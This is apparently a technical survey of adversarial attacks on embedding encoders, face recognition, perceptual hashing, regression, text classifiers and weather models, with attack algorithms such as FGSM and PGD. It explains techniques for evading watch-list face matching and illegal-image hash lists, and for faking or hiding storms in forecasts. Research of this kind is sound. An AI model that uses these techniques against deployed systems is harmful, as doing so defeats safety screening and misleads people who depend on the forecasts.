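If all embeddings have length 1, an untargeted attack that pushes an embedding away from a reference point $r$ is also a targeted attack on $-r$, the point farthest from $r$. Since $\mathrm{sim}(z, r) = -\mathrm{sim}(z, -r)$, minimising the similarity to $r$ is the same as maximising the similarity to $-r$. In practice the attacker will hardly ever reach $-r$, and perhaps no natural image has an embedding there.

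### A text is an unsteady reference point

The correct caption seems to be the closest thing an image embedding has to a true value, but the same class can have many correct captions. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, attacked images of six kinds of animal by minimising their similarity to "A photo of a {label}". All the attacks lowered this similarity. They then compared the same images with richer descriptions written by a language model, such as "A platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill". Only 64.8% of the attacked images had become less similar to these descriptions. With a third measure, which compares parts of the image with the descriptions, the figure was 28.6%. The remaining images had become more similar to the descriptions of their own class.

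Measured against one sentence, then, every attack did damage, while measured against other sentences about the same animal, many attacks did the opposite. Zhang, Huang and colleagues respond by minimising the average similarity to several descriptions. If $u$ is the image embedding, scaled to length 1, and $t_1, \dots, t_K$ are the description embeddings, also of length 1, then

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \langle u, t_k \rangle = \Big\langle u,\; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} t_k \Big\rangle .$$

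The average similarity to many descriptions is the inner product with their average embedding, so an attack on many descriptions is the same as an attack with a class average as its reference point. Averaging makes the result depend less on any particular wording, though somebody still has to choose the descriptions.

### Matching another input's embedding

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, aimed at the embedding of another input. They started from two images, a source to alter and a guide to imitate, and solved

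$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \big\| f(x+\delta) - f(x_t) \big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $x$ is the source, $x_t$ is the guide and $f$ is the output of one of the inner layers of an image classifier. The altered image should look like the source to a person and like the guide to the rest of the network.

In a test on 100 random pairs of source and guide images, with a budget of 10 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel, the classifier never gave the altered image the source's label. In 95% of cases it gave the guide's label, although the objective contains no labels. In 71% of pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the embeddings of other images. Even with a budget of 5, the attack brought the embedding at least a fifth closer to the guide's in 99.9% of more than 20,000 pairs.

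Sabour and colleagues call such images "feature adversaries" and distinguish them from "label adversaries", which are optimised to be misclassified. A label attack can stop once the image crosses the decision boundary, whereas a feature attack continues until the image's embedding lies among those of images like the guide. By the paper's measurements, the embedding looks typical there.

This is useful to an attacker who doesn't know the downstream task. If the two embeddings were identical, any downstream program $h$ would produce the same output for both, because $h$ receives only the embedding. In practice some distance $\eta$ remains between them, but if the output of $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the two outputs differ by at most $L\eta$. A close match is therefore enough for any task whose output isn't too sensitive to small changes in the embedding.

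Soon afterwards, *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) generalised the target to any vector the attacker chooses, such as the embedding of another input or the average embedding of ten photos of the same person. A drawback is that the attacker may choose a vector that no input produces.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska applied feature matching to a common situation where a company builds a private classifier on top of a public encoder. The attacker can download the encoder but has no access to the classifier. Using the public encoder MoCo v2, they altered photos of cats to match the embeddings of dogs, and vice versa. A classifier not used in the attack labelled 63% of the altered photos as the other species after 10 optimisation steps, and 76% after 50.

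### Targeted attacks without a known task

Research on "downstream-agnostic" attacks, which are meant to work on any downstream task, has mostly focused on untargeted goals. In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023), the attacker has the encoder, knows neither its training data nor the downstream task, and tries to make downstream classifiers fail. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) still assumes an untargeted attacker. This focus is understandable because an attacker who doesn't know the task has no list of labels to pick a target from.

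Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, pick an image instead of a label. The attacker chooses a "threat image" $x_t$ and looks for a perturbation within the budget such that

$$\big\| f(x_t) - f(x+\delta) \big\|_2 \le \eta .$$

This is the targeted goal region from before, a ball of radius $\eta$ around the target. The attack succeeds if the downstream classifier gives the altered image the same label as the threat image, even if that label is wrong. For example, if the classifier mistakes the threat image for a horse, the attack succeeds when the classifier labels the altered image a horse too.

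Lei and colleagues tested ten encoders trained on CIFAR10, a dataset of small photos. The attacker prepared the attack on one of three datasets, each with ten classes, and the user trained a classifier on the same dataset or a different one.

| Attacker's data | User's data | Average success | Range over encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | CIFAR10 | 100% | 99.98–100% |
| CIFAR10 | STL10 | 93% | 73–100% |
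| CIFAR10 | ANIMALS10 | 61% | 21–98% |
| STL10 | ANIMALS10 | 89% | 51–99.9% |

In the other five combinations, the average success rate was at least 94%. The choice of threat image made only a moderate difference. For nine further threat images, tested on one encoder, the averages ranged from 84% to 100%. These are strong results, but in some combinations the "unknown task" is very similar to the attacker's dataset, since CIFAR10 and STL10 share nine of their ten classes. The lowest average comes from a dataset that differs more from the attacker's, and the result there depends heavily on the encoder.

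Four years before Lei and colleagues, Petrov and Kwiatkowska matched the embeddings of chosen targets on a pre-trained encoder, with a classifier the attacker never saw. Lei and colleagues' claim to the first targeted attack on such encoders is therefore too broad. The objective is also essentially that of Sabour and colleagues. Lei and colleagues add a neural network that generates a perturbation for each new image, and much broader tests.

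Lei and colleagues' experiments also show why a targeted attack usually needs a separate perturbation for each image. It has to move embeddings from many starting points to the same place, so each needs a different shift, whereas an untargeted attack may need only one perturbation that pushes every embedding away from where it was. With one fixed perturbation for all images, average success was 35% on CIFAR10, 76% on STL10 and 9% on ANIMALS10. With a perturbation for each image, it was above 99.9% on all three.

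The choice of distance also affects whether the attack succeeds. In Lei and colleagues' comparison, Euclidean distance worked for every encoder, while cosine similarity gave 100% success on CIFAR10 for three of the six encoders, 11% for one and 0% for two. They suggest that cosine similarity misses changes in the length of the embedding. This may partly explain the failures, since length can affect a classifier's decision. But with ten classes, about 10% of images should get the target label even without an attack, so a rate of 0% suggests that the attack systematically pushed images into other classes.

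An attacker who doesn't know the task is safer using Euclidean distance than cosine similarity. If an embedding lies within $\eta$ of a target of length $\ell > \eta$, the angle between them is at most $\arcsin(\eta/\ell)$, so a close Euclidean match is also a close cosine match. A close cosine match can still be far from the target in Euclidean distance, because cosine similarity ignores length.

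### How a task turns embeddings back into decisions

Once the task is known, there is a threshold again, and success becomes a yes-or-no question.

A face recognition system stores an embedding of each enrolled person and matches a new photo to that person if the similarity between their embeddings is above a threshold. In a dodging attack, a person avoids matching their own stored embedding, for instance because they are on a watch list. In an impersonation attack, they match somebody else's. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) includes the feature matching of Sabour and colleagues among the attacks on such systems.

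**Retrieval.** A search engine ranks images by their similarity to a query and shows the best $k$. A seller who wants a product photo to appear must make it more similar to the query than the image now in place $k$. If the image in tenth place has a similarity of 0.31, any embedding with a higher similarity will do. An attacker can also alter the query instead of the database. Lei and colleagues did this with their threat images and report an average top-10 success rate of 80% when the attacker used CIFAR10 and the search ran on ANIMALS10. In the other eight combinations, the average was at least 94%.

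**Perceptual hashing.** A perceptual hash is a short string of bits that should stay almost the same when somebody crops or compresses the image. Platforms recognise copies of known illegal images by comparing hashes against a list. Two images match if their hashes differ in at most a few bits. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a listed image so that its hash no longer matches. In a collision attack, the attacker changes a harmless image so that its hash matches a listed one, which could flood the platform with false alarms or get an innocent user into trouble.

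Dodging and evasion are untargeted. The attacker wants to move the embedding away from a reference point and doesn't care where it ends up. The reference point is the stored embedding or the listed hash, which usually differs slightly from the clean output.

Impersonation, entering the top $k$ and collision are not targeted attacks in the strict sense, even though each involves a particular person, query or image.

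The system accepts any embedding on the right side of its threshold, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one over another. Each goal is semi-targeted because it is an inequality constraint on the output.

Such a constraint can be loose when the output is a hash. If a hash has 64 bits and the system accepts up to 8 differing bits, more than five billion different hashes match any listed one. Even if the system requires identical hashes, different embeddings can match. In some systems, each bit records which side of a plane the embedding lies on, so a given hash matches a whole region of embeddings, defined by 64 inequalities.

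Knowing the task therefore makes the attacker's job easier. An impersonator who knows the threshold can stop once they reach it. Lei and colleagues' attacker doesn't know where any threshold will be, so they have to get as close to the threat image as possible, which turns a semi-targeted goal into a targeted one.

### An identity check in degrees

Suppose all embeddings have length 1, so they lie on a sphere. Two embeddings match if the angle between them is at most 60 degrees (a cosine similarity of at least 0.5). The embedding of a new photo of Anna is 20 degrees from her stored embedding and 90 degrees from Ben's.

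- To dodge, the attacker must bring the photo more than 60 degrees from Anna's stored embedding. The shortest way is to move directly away from it, by just over 40 degrees.
- To impersonate Ben, the attacker must bring the photo within 60 degrees of his stored embedding. Moving straight towards it takes 30 degrees.

Impersonation requires a smaller move than dodging here, although it is the more specific goal, and it doesn't achieve dodging. The photo started 20 degrees from Anna's stored embedding and moved by 30, so it is now at most 50 degrees away and matches both Anna and the person being impersonated. The goals also fail to nest for forecasts, where hitting a target need not cause a large error.

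In general, let $a$ be the photo's angle to its owner, $b$ its angle to the other person and $m$ the match threshold, with $a < m < b$. Dodging takes a move of $m - a$ and impersonation a move of $b - m$, so impersonation is the shorter one exactly when

$$a + b < 2m .$$

In the example, 110 is less than 120. When this inequality holds, the photo still matches its owner after the shortest impersonation move, because its angle to the owner is then at most $a + (b - m)$, which is less than $m$. With a stricter threshold of 45 degrees, dodging becomes the shorter move, taking 25 degrees while impersonation takes 45.

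The untargeted goal can be harder even though far more embeddings satisfy it. If embeddings have 512 coordinates, fewer than one in $10^{30}$ points on the sphere lie within 60 degrees of Ben, while nearly all points lie more than 60 degrees from Anna. The difficulty depends on the distance to the nearest point in the goal region, which the region's size doesn't determine.

An attacker may want the photo to match Ben and no longer match Anna. To do this, the attacker has to move the photo's embedding between 40 and about 70 degrees, depending on where Anna's stored embedding lies. The distance is shortest if her embedding is on the opposite side of the photo's from Ben's, because moving the photo's embedding towards Ben's then also moves it directly away from hers.

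The result also depends on whether the system checks a claimed identity against a threshold or names the enrolled person whose embedding is closest. A system that names the closest person would still name Anna after the 30-degree move, since the photo is 60 degrees from Ben and at most 50 from her. It behaves like a classifier with one label per person, so a photo that it identifies as Ben is no longer identified as Anna.

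These angles measure how far the embedding moves, while the budget limits changes to the photo. Small pixel changes may move the embedding far in one direction but only slightly in another, so a 40-degree move away from Anna could need a smaller perturbation than a 30-degree move towards Ben.

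## How does each goal become an attack algorithm?

Most white-box attacks on models with continuous outputs use algorithms developed for classifiers. The attacker writes the goal as a loss, a single number that depends on the input, then uses the model's gradients to change the input in a way that raises or lowers the loss. To pursue a different goal, the attacker changes only the loss.

### A single gradient step

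The simplest algorithm is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed for classifiers in 2014. Let $g = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by about

$$g^\top \delta = \sum_i g_i\, \delta_i .$$

Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the attacker can choose each $\delta_i$ separately from the range $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. The loss rises most if every entry moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient:

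$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g).$$

An attacker who wants to lower the loss subtracts the step instead of adding it.

Under other norms the best step has a different shape. Balda and colleagues give a formula for any $L_p$ budget with $p > 1$, where $q = p/(p-1)$ as before and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries:

$$\delta = \epsilon \, \frac{\mathrm{sign}(g) \odot |g|^{q-1}}{\|g\|_q^{\,q-1}} .$$

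For $p = 2$ this is a step of length $\epsilon$ along the gradient. The $L_1$ norm, which adds up the absolute changes, is the limiting case, and there the attacker spends the whole budget on the entry with the largest gradient. Take a model with two inputs, a gradient of $(3, -4)$ and a budget of 0.1:

| Budget | Best step | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | $(0.1, -0.1)$ | 0.7 |
| $L_2$ | $(0.06, -0.08)$ | 0.5 |
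| $L_1$ | $(0, -0.1)$ | 0.4 |

### Repeated steps, with one update for each goal

FGSM relies on the gradient at the clean input, which may point in the wrong direction once the input has moved a short distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step takes the input outside the budget, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest allowed point. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, this means clipping every entry to within $\epsilon$ of its original value.

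Heinrich and colleagues use the following updates for the three goals:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{untargeted:} \quad & x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\big\{x_k + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(f(x_k), y)\big\} \\
\text{targeted:} \quad & x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\big\{x_k - \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(f(x_k), y_{\text{adv}})\big\} \\
\text{semi-targeted:} \quad & x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\big\{x_k + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla \big[\mathcal{L}(f(x_k), y) - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{[a,b]}(f(x_k))\big]\big\}
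\end{aligned}$$

The untargeted update increases the loss, and the targeted update reduces the distance to the target. The semi-targeted update increases the loss minus a weighted penalty $\mathcal{L}_{[a,b]}$, which measures how far the output is from the allowed range between $a$ and $b$. Heinrich and colleagues set the penalty weight $\lambda$ to 1000.

A weight of 1000 sounds extreme, but it doesn't make the steps any longer, because the sign function discards the size of the gradient. It only determines which of the two terms wins when they disagree. Go back to the wind forecast with a true value of 0.44 and an allowed band from 0.50 to 0.55, and suppose that both the loss and the penalty are squared distances. Above the band, the attacker's objective is $(z - 0.44)^2 - \lambda (z - 0.55)^2$. For $\lambda > 1$, it peaks at

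$$z = 0.55 + \frac{0.55 - 0.44}{\lambda - 1}.$$

With a penalty weight of 1000, the forecast overshoots the band by about 0.0001, and with a weight of 10, by about 0.012. At a weight of 1 or less, the penalty is never large enough to offset the loss, so the forecast keeps rising until the attack has used its whole budget. The penalty method therefore satisfies the constraint only approximately, although a large weight makes the violation negligible.

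Increasing the loss at each step can also lead to the wrong end of the reachable set. The clean forecast in this example is 0.40, slightly below the truth, so the untargeted update lowers it until it reaches 0.25, the worst reachable output. If the reachable set ran from 0.35 to 0.60 instead, the same update would stop at 0.35, with an error of 0.09. It would miss the error of 0.16 at 0.60, because moving there would first make the forecast more accurate. With a single output, the attacker can avoid this problem by running one attack upwards and one downwards and keeping the result with the larger error.

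### When the gradient is zero at the start

An untargeted attack that measures damage from the clean output can't take its first step. As before, let $J$ be the matrix of the model's sensitivities, known as the Jacobian. The gradient of the squared distance from the clean output is

$$\nabla_\delta \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|^2 = 2 J^\top \big(f(x+\delta) - f(x)\big),$$

with $J$ taken at $x + \delta$. At $\delta = 0$ the difference in the brackets is zero, so the gradient is zero too. The distance is at its minimum there, and FGSM and PGD both stay where they are. Label-free attacks on encoders have this problem whether they use Euclidean distance or cosine similarity, since the similarity of an embedding to itself is already at its maximum of 1.

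The remedy is to start somewhere else. Balda and colleagues compute the gradient at a random point near the input. Petrov and Kwiatkowska do much the same in their label-free versions of the two algorithms, U-FGSM and U-PGD (the U stands for "unsupervised"). U-FGSM compares the embedding of the input with that of a slightly perturbed copy, so that the gradient isn't zero, and takes one step. U-PGD starts from a random point within the budget and then repeats

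$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\big\{x_k + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla d\big(f(x_k), f(x)\big)\big\},$$

where $d$ is the distance between embeddings. The targeted version subtracts the step and replaces $f(x)$ with the embedding of the target input. It would work without the random start, because the two embeddings differ from the beginning. Heinrich and colleagues left out the random start after preliminary tests in which it made no significant difference. Their untargeted loss measures the error from the true value, which a forecast hardly ever matches exactly.

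An attack that starts from a random perturbation usually still moves toward the direction to which the model is most sensitive. For example, if the model is roughly linear with Jacobian $J = \mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$, it triples changes to the first input and leaves changes to the second as they are. After a random start $\delta_0$, the gradient is $2J^\top J \delta_0$. If $\delta_0 = (0.05, 0.05)$, the gradient points along $(9, 1)$, and multiplying by $J^\top J$ again gives $(81, 1)$. The change to the first input soon dominates, unless the random start leaves that input unchanged.

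Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove a general version of this. They study PGD that maximises the distance between clean and perturbed outputs, using the gradient itself instead of its sign when the budget is $L_2$. As the step size grows, the algorithm becomes the power method, a standard procedure for finding the direction a matrix stretches most. In their experiments on image classifiers, the perturbations lined up with the directions the models stretched most.

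### The smallest perturbation for a given shift

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the largest effect. Meng and colleagues also do the reverse. Their CW-R attack adapts Carlini and Wagner's attack on classifiers to regression, and searches for the smallest perturbation that raises the output by at least $t$. It minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2 + c \cdot \max\{f(x) + t - f(x'),\, 0\}.$$

The left-hand term is the size of the perturbation, and the maximum is the amount by which the output still falls short of the required shift. The number $c$ sets how heavily this shortfall is penalized.

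The right penalty coefficient $c$ on the shortfall depends on the model. If the model is linear with weights $w$, a perturbation of length $s$ can reduce the shortfall by $s\|w\|_2$. This adds $s$ to the objective and subtracts $c\,s\|w\|_2$. When $c$ is below $1/\|w\|_2$, the objective is smallest with no perturbation. Above that value, the best perturbation achieves the shift $t$ exactly and has length $t/\|w\|_2$. For example, with $\|w\|_2 = 2$ and $t = 0.2$, the attack fails when $c$ is below 0.5 and finds a perturbation of length 0.1 when $c$ is above 0.5.

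Real models are not linear, so CW-R uses binary search to look for a suitable value of $c$. It raises $c$ when the attack fails, lowers it when the attack succeeds, and keeps the smallest perturbation that worked. To keep every input entry between 0 and 1 without clipping, it writes each entry as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh \omega + 1)$, which always lies in that range, and optimises $\omega$ without constraints.

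Meng and colleagues' other attack, IFGSM-R, takes repeated sign steps to reduce the shortfall within a fixed budget, and stops once the shortfall is zero. For neural networks on EEG data, CW-R's perturbations were about a quarter to a half as large as IFGSM-R's, but took much more computation to find. The comparison somewhat favours CW-R because it uses the $L_2$ norm, which CW-R minimises, while IFGSM-R's sign steps change every entry by the same amount, including entries that barely affect the output.

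### The worst case for a linear model

For a linear regression model $f(x) = w^\top x$, the attacker doesn't need to search at all. Let $r = w^\top x - y$ be the residual, the model's error on the clean input. The perturbation changes the error to $r + w^\top \delta$. Within the budget, $w^\top \delta$ can take any value from $-\epsilon\|w\|_*$ to $\epsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm of the weights:

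$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} w^\top \delta .$$

For an $L_p$ budget the dual norm is the $L_q$ norm from before. The attacker does the most damage by adding to the existing error, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \big(w^\top (x + \delta) - y\big)^2 = \big(|r| + \epsilon \|w\|_*\big)^2 .$$

*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) uses this identity for $L_p$ budgets, and *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) proves the version for the absolute error under any norm.

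Suppose a linear model forecasts wind power from three wind speeds, with weights of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 per metre per second, and the attacker may change each speed by up to 0.5 metres per second. This is an $L_\infty$ budget, whose dual norm is the $L_1$ norm. The $L_1$ norm of the weights is 0.10, so the attacker can shift the forecast by up to 0.05 either way. If the clean forecast is 0.40 and the truth is 0.44, the attacker can increase the error from 0.04 to 0.09. The squared error then rises about fivefold, from 0.0016 to 0.0081, although the shift is only slightly larger than the clean forecast's error.

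The other two goals don't require a search either. The reachable set is the interval from 0.35 to 0.45, and the attacker picks the best point in it.

The formula also simplifies defence. Adversarial training normally requires attacking the training inputs repeatedly, but for a linear model it becomes an ordinary optimisation problem. The worst-case squared error is a convex function of the weights, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

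### Several outputs at once

When a model has several outputs and is roughly linear near $x$, a perturbation $\delta$ moves the output by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the model's Jacobian at $x$. The reachable set is therefore roughly the image of the budget ball under $J$, centred on the clean output. For an $L_2$ budget, this image is an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions.

The singular value decomposition of $J$ gives the axes of the ellipsoid. It finds perpendicular input directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ that $J$ maps to perpendicular output directions and stretches by the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, so the half-axes have lengths $\epsilon\sigma_1, \epsilon\sigma_2, \dots$. Balda and colleagues conclude that the best untargeted perturbation, with the clean output as reference point, is $\pm\epsilon v_1$, which shifts the output by $\epsilon\sigma_1$.

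Take the Jacobian $\mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$ again, with a Euclidean budget of 0.1. The attacker can produce every shift $(s_1, s_2)$ with

$$\left(\frac{s_1}{3}\right)^2 + s_2^2 \le 0.1^2 ,$$

which is an ellipse with half-axes 0.3 and 0.1.

- **Untargeted.** The attacker spends the whole budget on the first input and shifts the output by $(0.3, 0)$ or $(-0.3, 0)$, a distance of 0.30.
- **Targeted.** The attacker wants a shift of $(0, 0.2)$. The nearest reachable shift is $(0, 0.1)$, so the attack misses its target by 0.1.
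- **Semi-targeted.** The attacker wants the largest shift in which the second output rises by at least 0.05. On the edge of the ellipse, the squared length of the shift is $0.09 - 8s_2^2$, so the attacker raises the second output no more than necessary. This gives a shift of about $(0.26, 0.05)$, with a length of 0.265.

The constraint makes the semi-targeted attacker's shift only about 12% smaller than the untargeted one. If the second output had to rise by 0.1, the most it can, the only reachable shift would be $(0, 0.1)$, a third as large as the untargeted one.

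The same geometry explains why random noise is a poor attack. On average, a random perturbation spreads its squared length evenly over all input directions, and a model may react strongly to only a few of them. Suppose a model has 10,000 inputs, and ten of its singular values are 3 and the rest are zero. A random perturbation of length 0.1 then typically shifts the output by about 0.01, compared with 0.3 for the best one. *JIVE* (2026), a paper on getting more varied samples from generative models, found that the singular values of two such models decay rapidly, and gives this as the reason random directions change their outputs so little.

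Under an $L_1$ budget, the attacker changes only the input whose column in $J$ is longest, which is a single pixel in a grey-scale image. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, at least one optimal perturbation changes every input by the full $\epsilon$, but the attacker still has to choose the sign of each change. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ combinations of signs, and Balda and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is likely to exist. They propose choosing the signs one at a time, which is fast but may miss the best combination.

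Attackers rarely compute the full matrix $J$, which has nearly a trillion entries for a model that maps colour images of 680 by 480 pixels to images of the same size. PGD only needs products of $J$ or $J^\top$ with a vector, which a forward and a backward pass through the network provide. It recomputes these products after every step, which helps because the network's true reachable set is only approximately an ellipsoid. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) warn in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* that the linear approximation predicts no effect in directions that $J$ maps to zero, although a perturbation in those directions may still change the output through higher-order terms.

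### When the model already makes an error

The top singular direction is the best attack direction only if damage is measured from the clean output. Sun (2025) shows in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* that when the model already has an error $e$, the squared error grows fastest along $J^\top e$.

Suppose the model with Jacobian $\mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$ predicts the first output correctly and the second 0.04 too high. Then $J^\top e$ points along the second input, to which the model is less sensitive. With a budget of 0.005 or less, the best attack changes only that input. With a budget of 0.1, the best perturbation is within three degrees of the top singular direction. The existing error determines the direction of very small attacks, but the model's sensitivity has more influence as the budget grows.

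Sun studies neural operators, networks that imitate slow numerical solvers for physical equations. Here the true output changes with the input, and the solver can compute it for any altered input. An attack that only shifts the model's output may achieve nothing, because the correct solution may shift along with it. Sun therefore maximises

$$\|F(x + \delta) - G(x + \delta)\| ,$$

where $F$ is the model and $G$ the solver. The role of $J$ falls to the difference between the two Jacobians, $J_F - J_G$, and the attacker needs the solver's derivatives as well as the model's. On one fluid-flow problem, this attack raised the loss from 34.8 to 263.9. Few attackers have such a solver. A forecaster's attacker, for instance, can't look up what the weather would have been.

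### Text, where no norm measures meaning

All these algorithms use a norm on the input to determine which changes count as small. This fails for text, because inserting the word "not" is a tiny edit that reverses the meaning of a sentence, while a good paraphrase may change every word and keep the meaning.

In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) use a second, "proxy" encoder to measure how far a paraphrase is from the original in meaning. The attacker looks for the paraphrase that moves the victim model's embedding the most while moving the proxy embedding by at most $\eta$.

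To make this solvable, they describe the paraphrases near a given text by a vector $u$ of continuous coordinates, with $u = 0$ for the original. Let $J_M$ and $J_P$ be the Jacobians of the victim model's and the proxy's embeddings with respect to $u$, and let $A = J_M^\top J_M$ and $B = J_P^\top J_P$. For small $u$, the victim's embedding moves by a squared distance of $u^\top A u$ and the proxy's by $u^\top B u$, so the attacker solves

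$$\max_{u^\top B u \,\le\, \eta^2} \; u^\top A u .$$

The maximum is $\eta^2 \lambda^*$, where $\lambda^*$ is the top generalised eigenvalue of $A$ and $B$, which is the largest $\lambda$ for which $Au = \lambda Bu$ has a non-zero solution $u$. The attacker can therefore move the victim's embedding by at most $\eta\sqrt{\lambda^*}$. If $B$ is the identity matrix, the budget is Euclidean and $\sqrt{\lambda^*}$ is the top singular value of $J_M$.

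The attacker can shift the victim's embedding furthest in the direction where the ratio of the victim's sensitivity to the proxy's is largest. Let $J_M = \mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$ for the victim and $J_P = \mathrm{diag}(2, 0.25)$ for the proxy, with a proxy budget of 0.1. Along the first coordinate, the victim's embedding moves 1.5 times as far as the proxy's, so the attacker can shift it by 0.15. Along the second, it moves four times as far, so the attacker can shift it by 0.4. The victim is less sensitive to the second kind of rewording, but the proxy's embedding barely moves, so the attacker can reword the text much more within the budget.

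The result rests on several assumptions:

- Close to the original text, a smooth family of coordinates approximates the real paraphrases, although actual texts are discrete.
- The proxy reacts to every coordinate (in mathematical terms, $B$ is positive definite). If it missed a change that moves the victim's embedding, the attacker could use that change at no cost and the linear theory would set no limit.
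- The budget is small enough for both encoders to behave almost linearly.

The proxy also has to measure meaning accurately. If it doesn't detect an inserted "not", the altered text counts as a paraphrase under the theory.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on FinBERT, a model that classifies financial news as positive, negative or neutral. The direction that moves the model's embedding the most is rarely the one that changes the label. In squared distance, the largest shift was typically about 30 or 110 times the largest shift towards the decision boundary, depending on how they constructed the coordinates. An attacker who wants a different label should therefore use the direction that best moves the classifier's score, which can be computed from the same two Jacobians.

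The assumption of a small budget held up less well. In one test, the linear prediction matched the actual movement up to a proxy distance of about 0.03, but every generated paraphrase was at least about 0.25 away. At the largest budgets, the theory predicted that an attacker could flip the label of about 97% of the sentences, but a search through all the available paraphrases, at most 40 per sentence, flipped only about 39%. Part of the gap comes from the linear approximation and part from the short lists of candidates, so a failed search is weak evidence that a sentence is safe. The theory was better at ranking sentences. When one sentence had a successful paraphrase within the median budget and another did not, the theory's vulnerability score ranked the pair correctly 91% of the time.

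## What goals do attackers have against forecasts, driving models and robots?

An attacker benefits from a wrong output only through what people or machines do with it. If a forecast of electricity demand is too low, the grid operator may schedule too few power plants, so someone who wants a blackout would push the forecast down. If it is too high, the operator pays for plants it doesn't need, so someone who sells spare capacity would push it up. The semi-targeted attack that Chen, Tan and Zhang described in 2019 would suit either attacker.

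### Older studies of brain signals, steering and movement

In Meng and colleagues' experiments on drowsiness and reaction time, the attacker's semi-targeted goal was to raise the model's output by at least 0.2. Both of their attacks succeeded in nearly 100% of cases, while random noise of about the same size as the largest attack perturbations never did. Even without an attack, the models had a root mean square error of 0.13 to 0.24, so a single shift of 0.2 would be hard to tell from an ordinary error. The attacker benefits because the errors always have the same sign, which could, for instance, make a drowsy driver consistently look alert.

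*A Little Fog for a Large Turn* has an untargeted goal, although it doesn't use that term. It trains a network to add fog to photos of sunny roads so that a model's steering angle changes by at least 0.5 radians (about 30 degrees) in either direction. No norm limits the change to the image, but the fog has to look real, and a human driver would steer the same way with or without it. The predictions for this fog differed from those for ordinary synthetic fog by 1.09 radians on average for one steering model and by 0.76 for another. In a test with ten participants, just under half found the fog realistic enough. An untargeted goal makes sense here because the attack is more useful for testing than for crime. A criminal can't create fog on a particular road, but a carmaker wants to know how badly fog can affect a model's steering.

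The targeted attack of Koren and colleagues can change a model's prediction from a handshake to a punch. A robot that punches someone offering a handshake is dangerous, whereas a random wrong movement would only be a nuisance. Their other scenarios include an intruder who gets a robot guard to shake hands instead of fighting, and a passenger who keeps a robot ticket inspector from approaching. The attack changes only the depth coordinate of each joint. Changes of 3–4% of that coordinate's range were enough to produce nearly any target movement with one model, and 5–6% was enough with the other.

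To decide what counts as a punch, 82 people looked at the results of attacks with six different budgets and picked the weakest attack that produced a recognisable target movement. The resulting tolerance was about four times as large for a kick as for a push, so a kick can still be recognisable at a distance from the target that makes a push unrecognisable.

### Faking and hiding extreme weather

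Many AI weather models take the state of the atmosphere on a global grid, predict the state several hours later, and use that prediction as input for the next step. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) attacks Google's GenCast by slightly changing the starting state. It assumes that the attacker has compromised one of roughly a hundred weather satellites and has full access to the model. Full access is realistic because the leading weather models were public at the time. The attacker's budget allows an increase in noise of at most 0.25% of the standard deviation of the "background error", the usual gap between a short-range forecast and the data that later replace it.

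Imgrund and colleagues tried to make GenCast predict extreme wind, heat or rain in 100 large cities on random dates in 2022 by altering the data from two days earlier. On average, increasing the noise by about 0.08% was enough for extreme wind and temperature, and less than 0.05% was enough for extreme rain. With the full budget, the attack raised the predicted wind speed by 30.7 metres per second, the temperature by 24.6 °C and the rainfall over 12 hours by 221 millimetres.

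They describe the attack as steering the forecast to a "target", but the goal is semi-targeted because the attacker wants a value above a threshold and doesn't care which one. The objective can also cover a whole region $R$. To invent a storm over London, for example, the attacker would solve

$$\max_{\delta} \; \min_{r \in R} \; \text{wind}_r(x + \delta),$$

where $\text{wind}_r$ is the predicted wind speed at grid point $r$. Maximising the lowest wind speed in the region makes it windy everywhere, while maximising the average could produce one freak gust and calm weather around it.

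Other attackers want to hide a real disaster so that nobody prepares for it. Imgrund and colleagues tried this on three historical events, using data from two and a half days before the peak. Without the attack, GenCast correctly predicted heavy rain from the 2020 Cyclone Amphan. After the attack, the forecast showed the storm losing its rain over the ocean before it reached land. For Hurricane Katrina, the attacker lowered the predicted wind speed at the original landfall site near New Orleans and raised it at another site. The predicted storm centre moved too, even though Imgrund and colleagues locate it by air pressure, which the attack didn't optimise.

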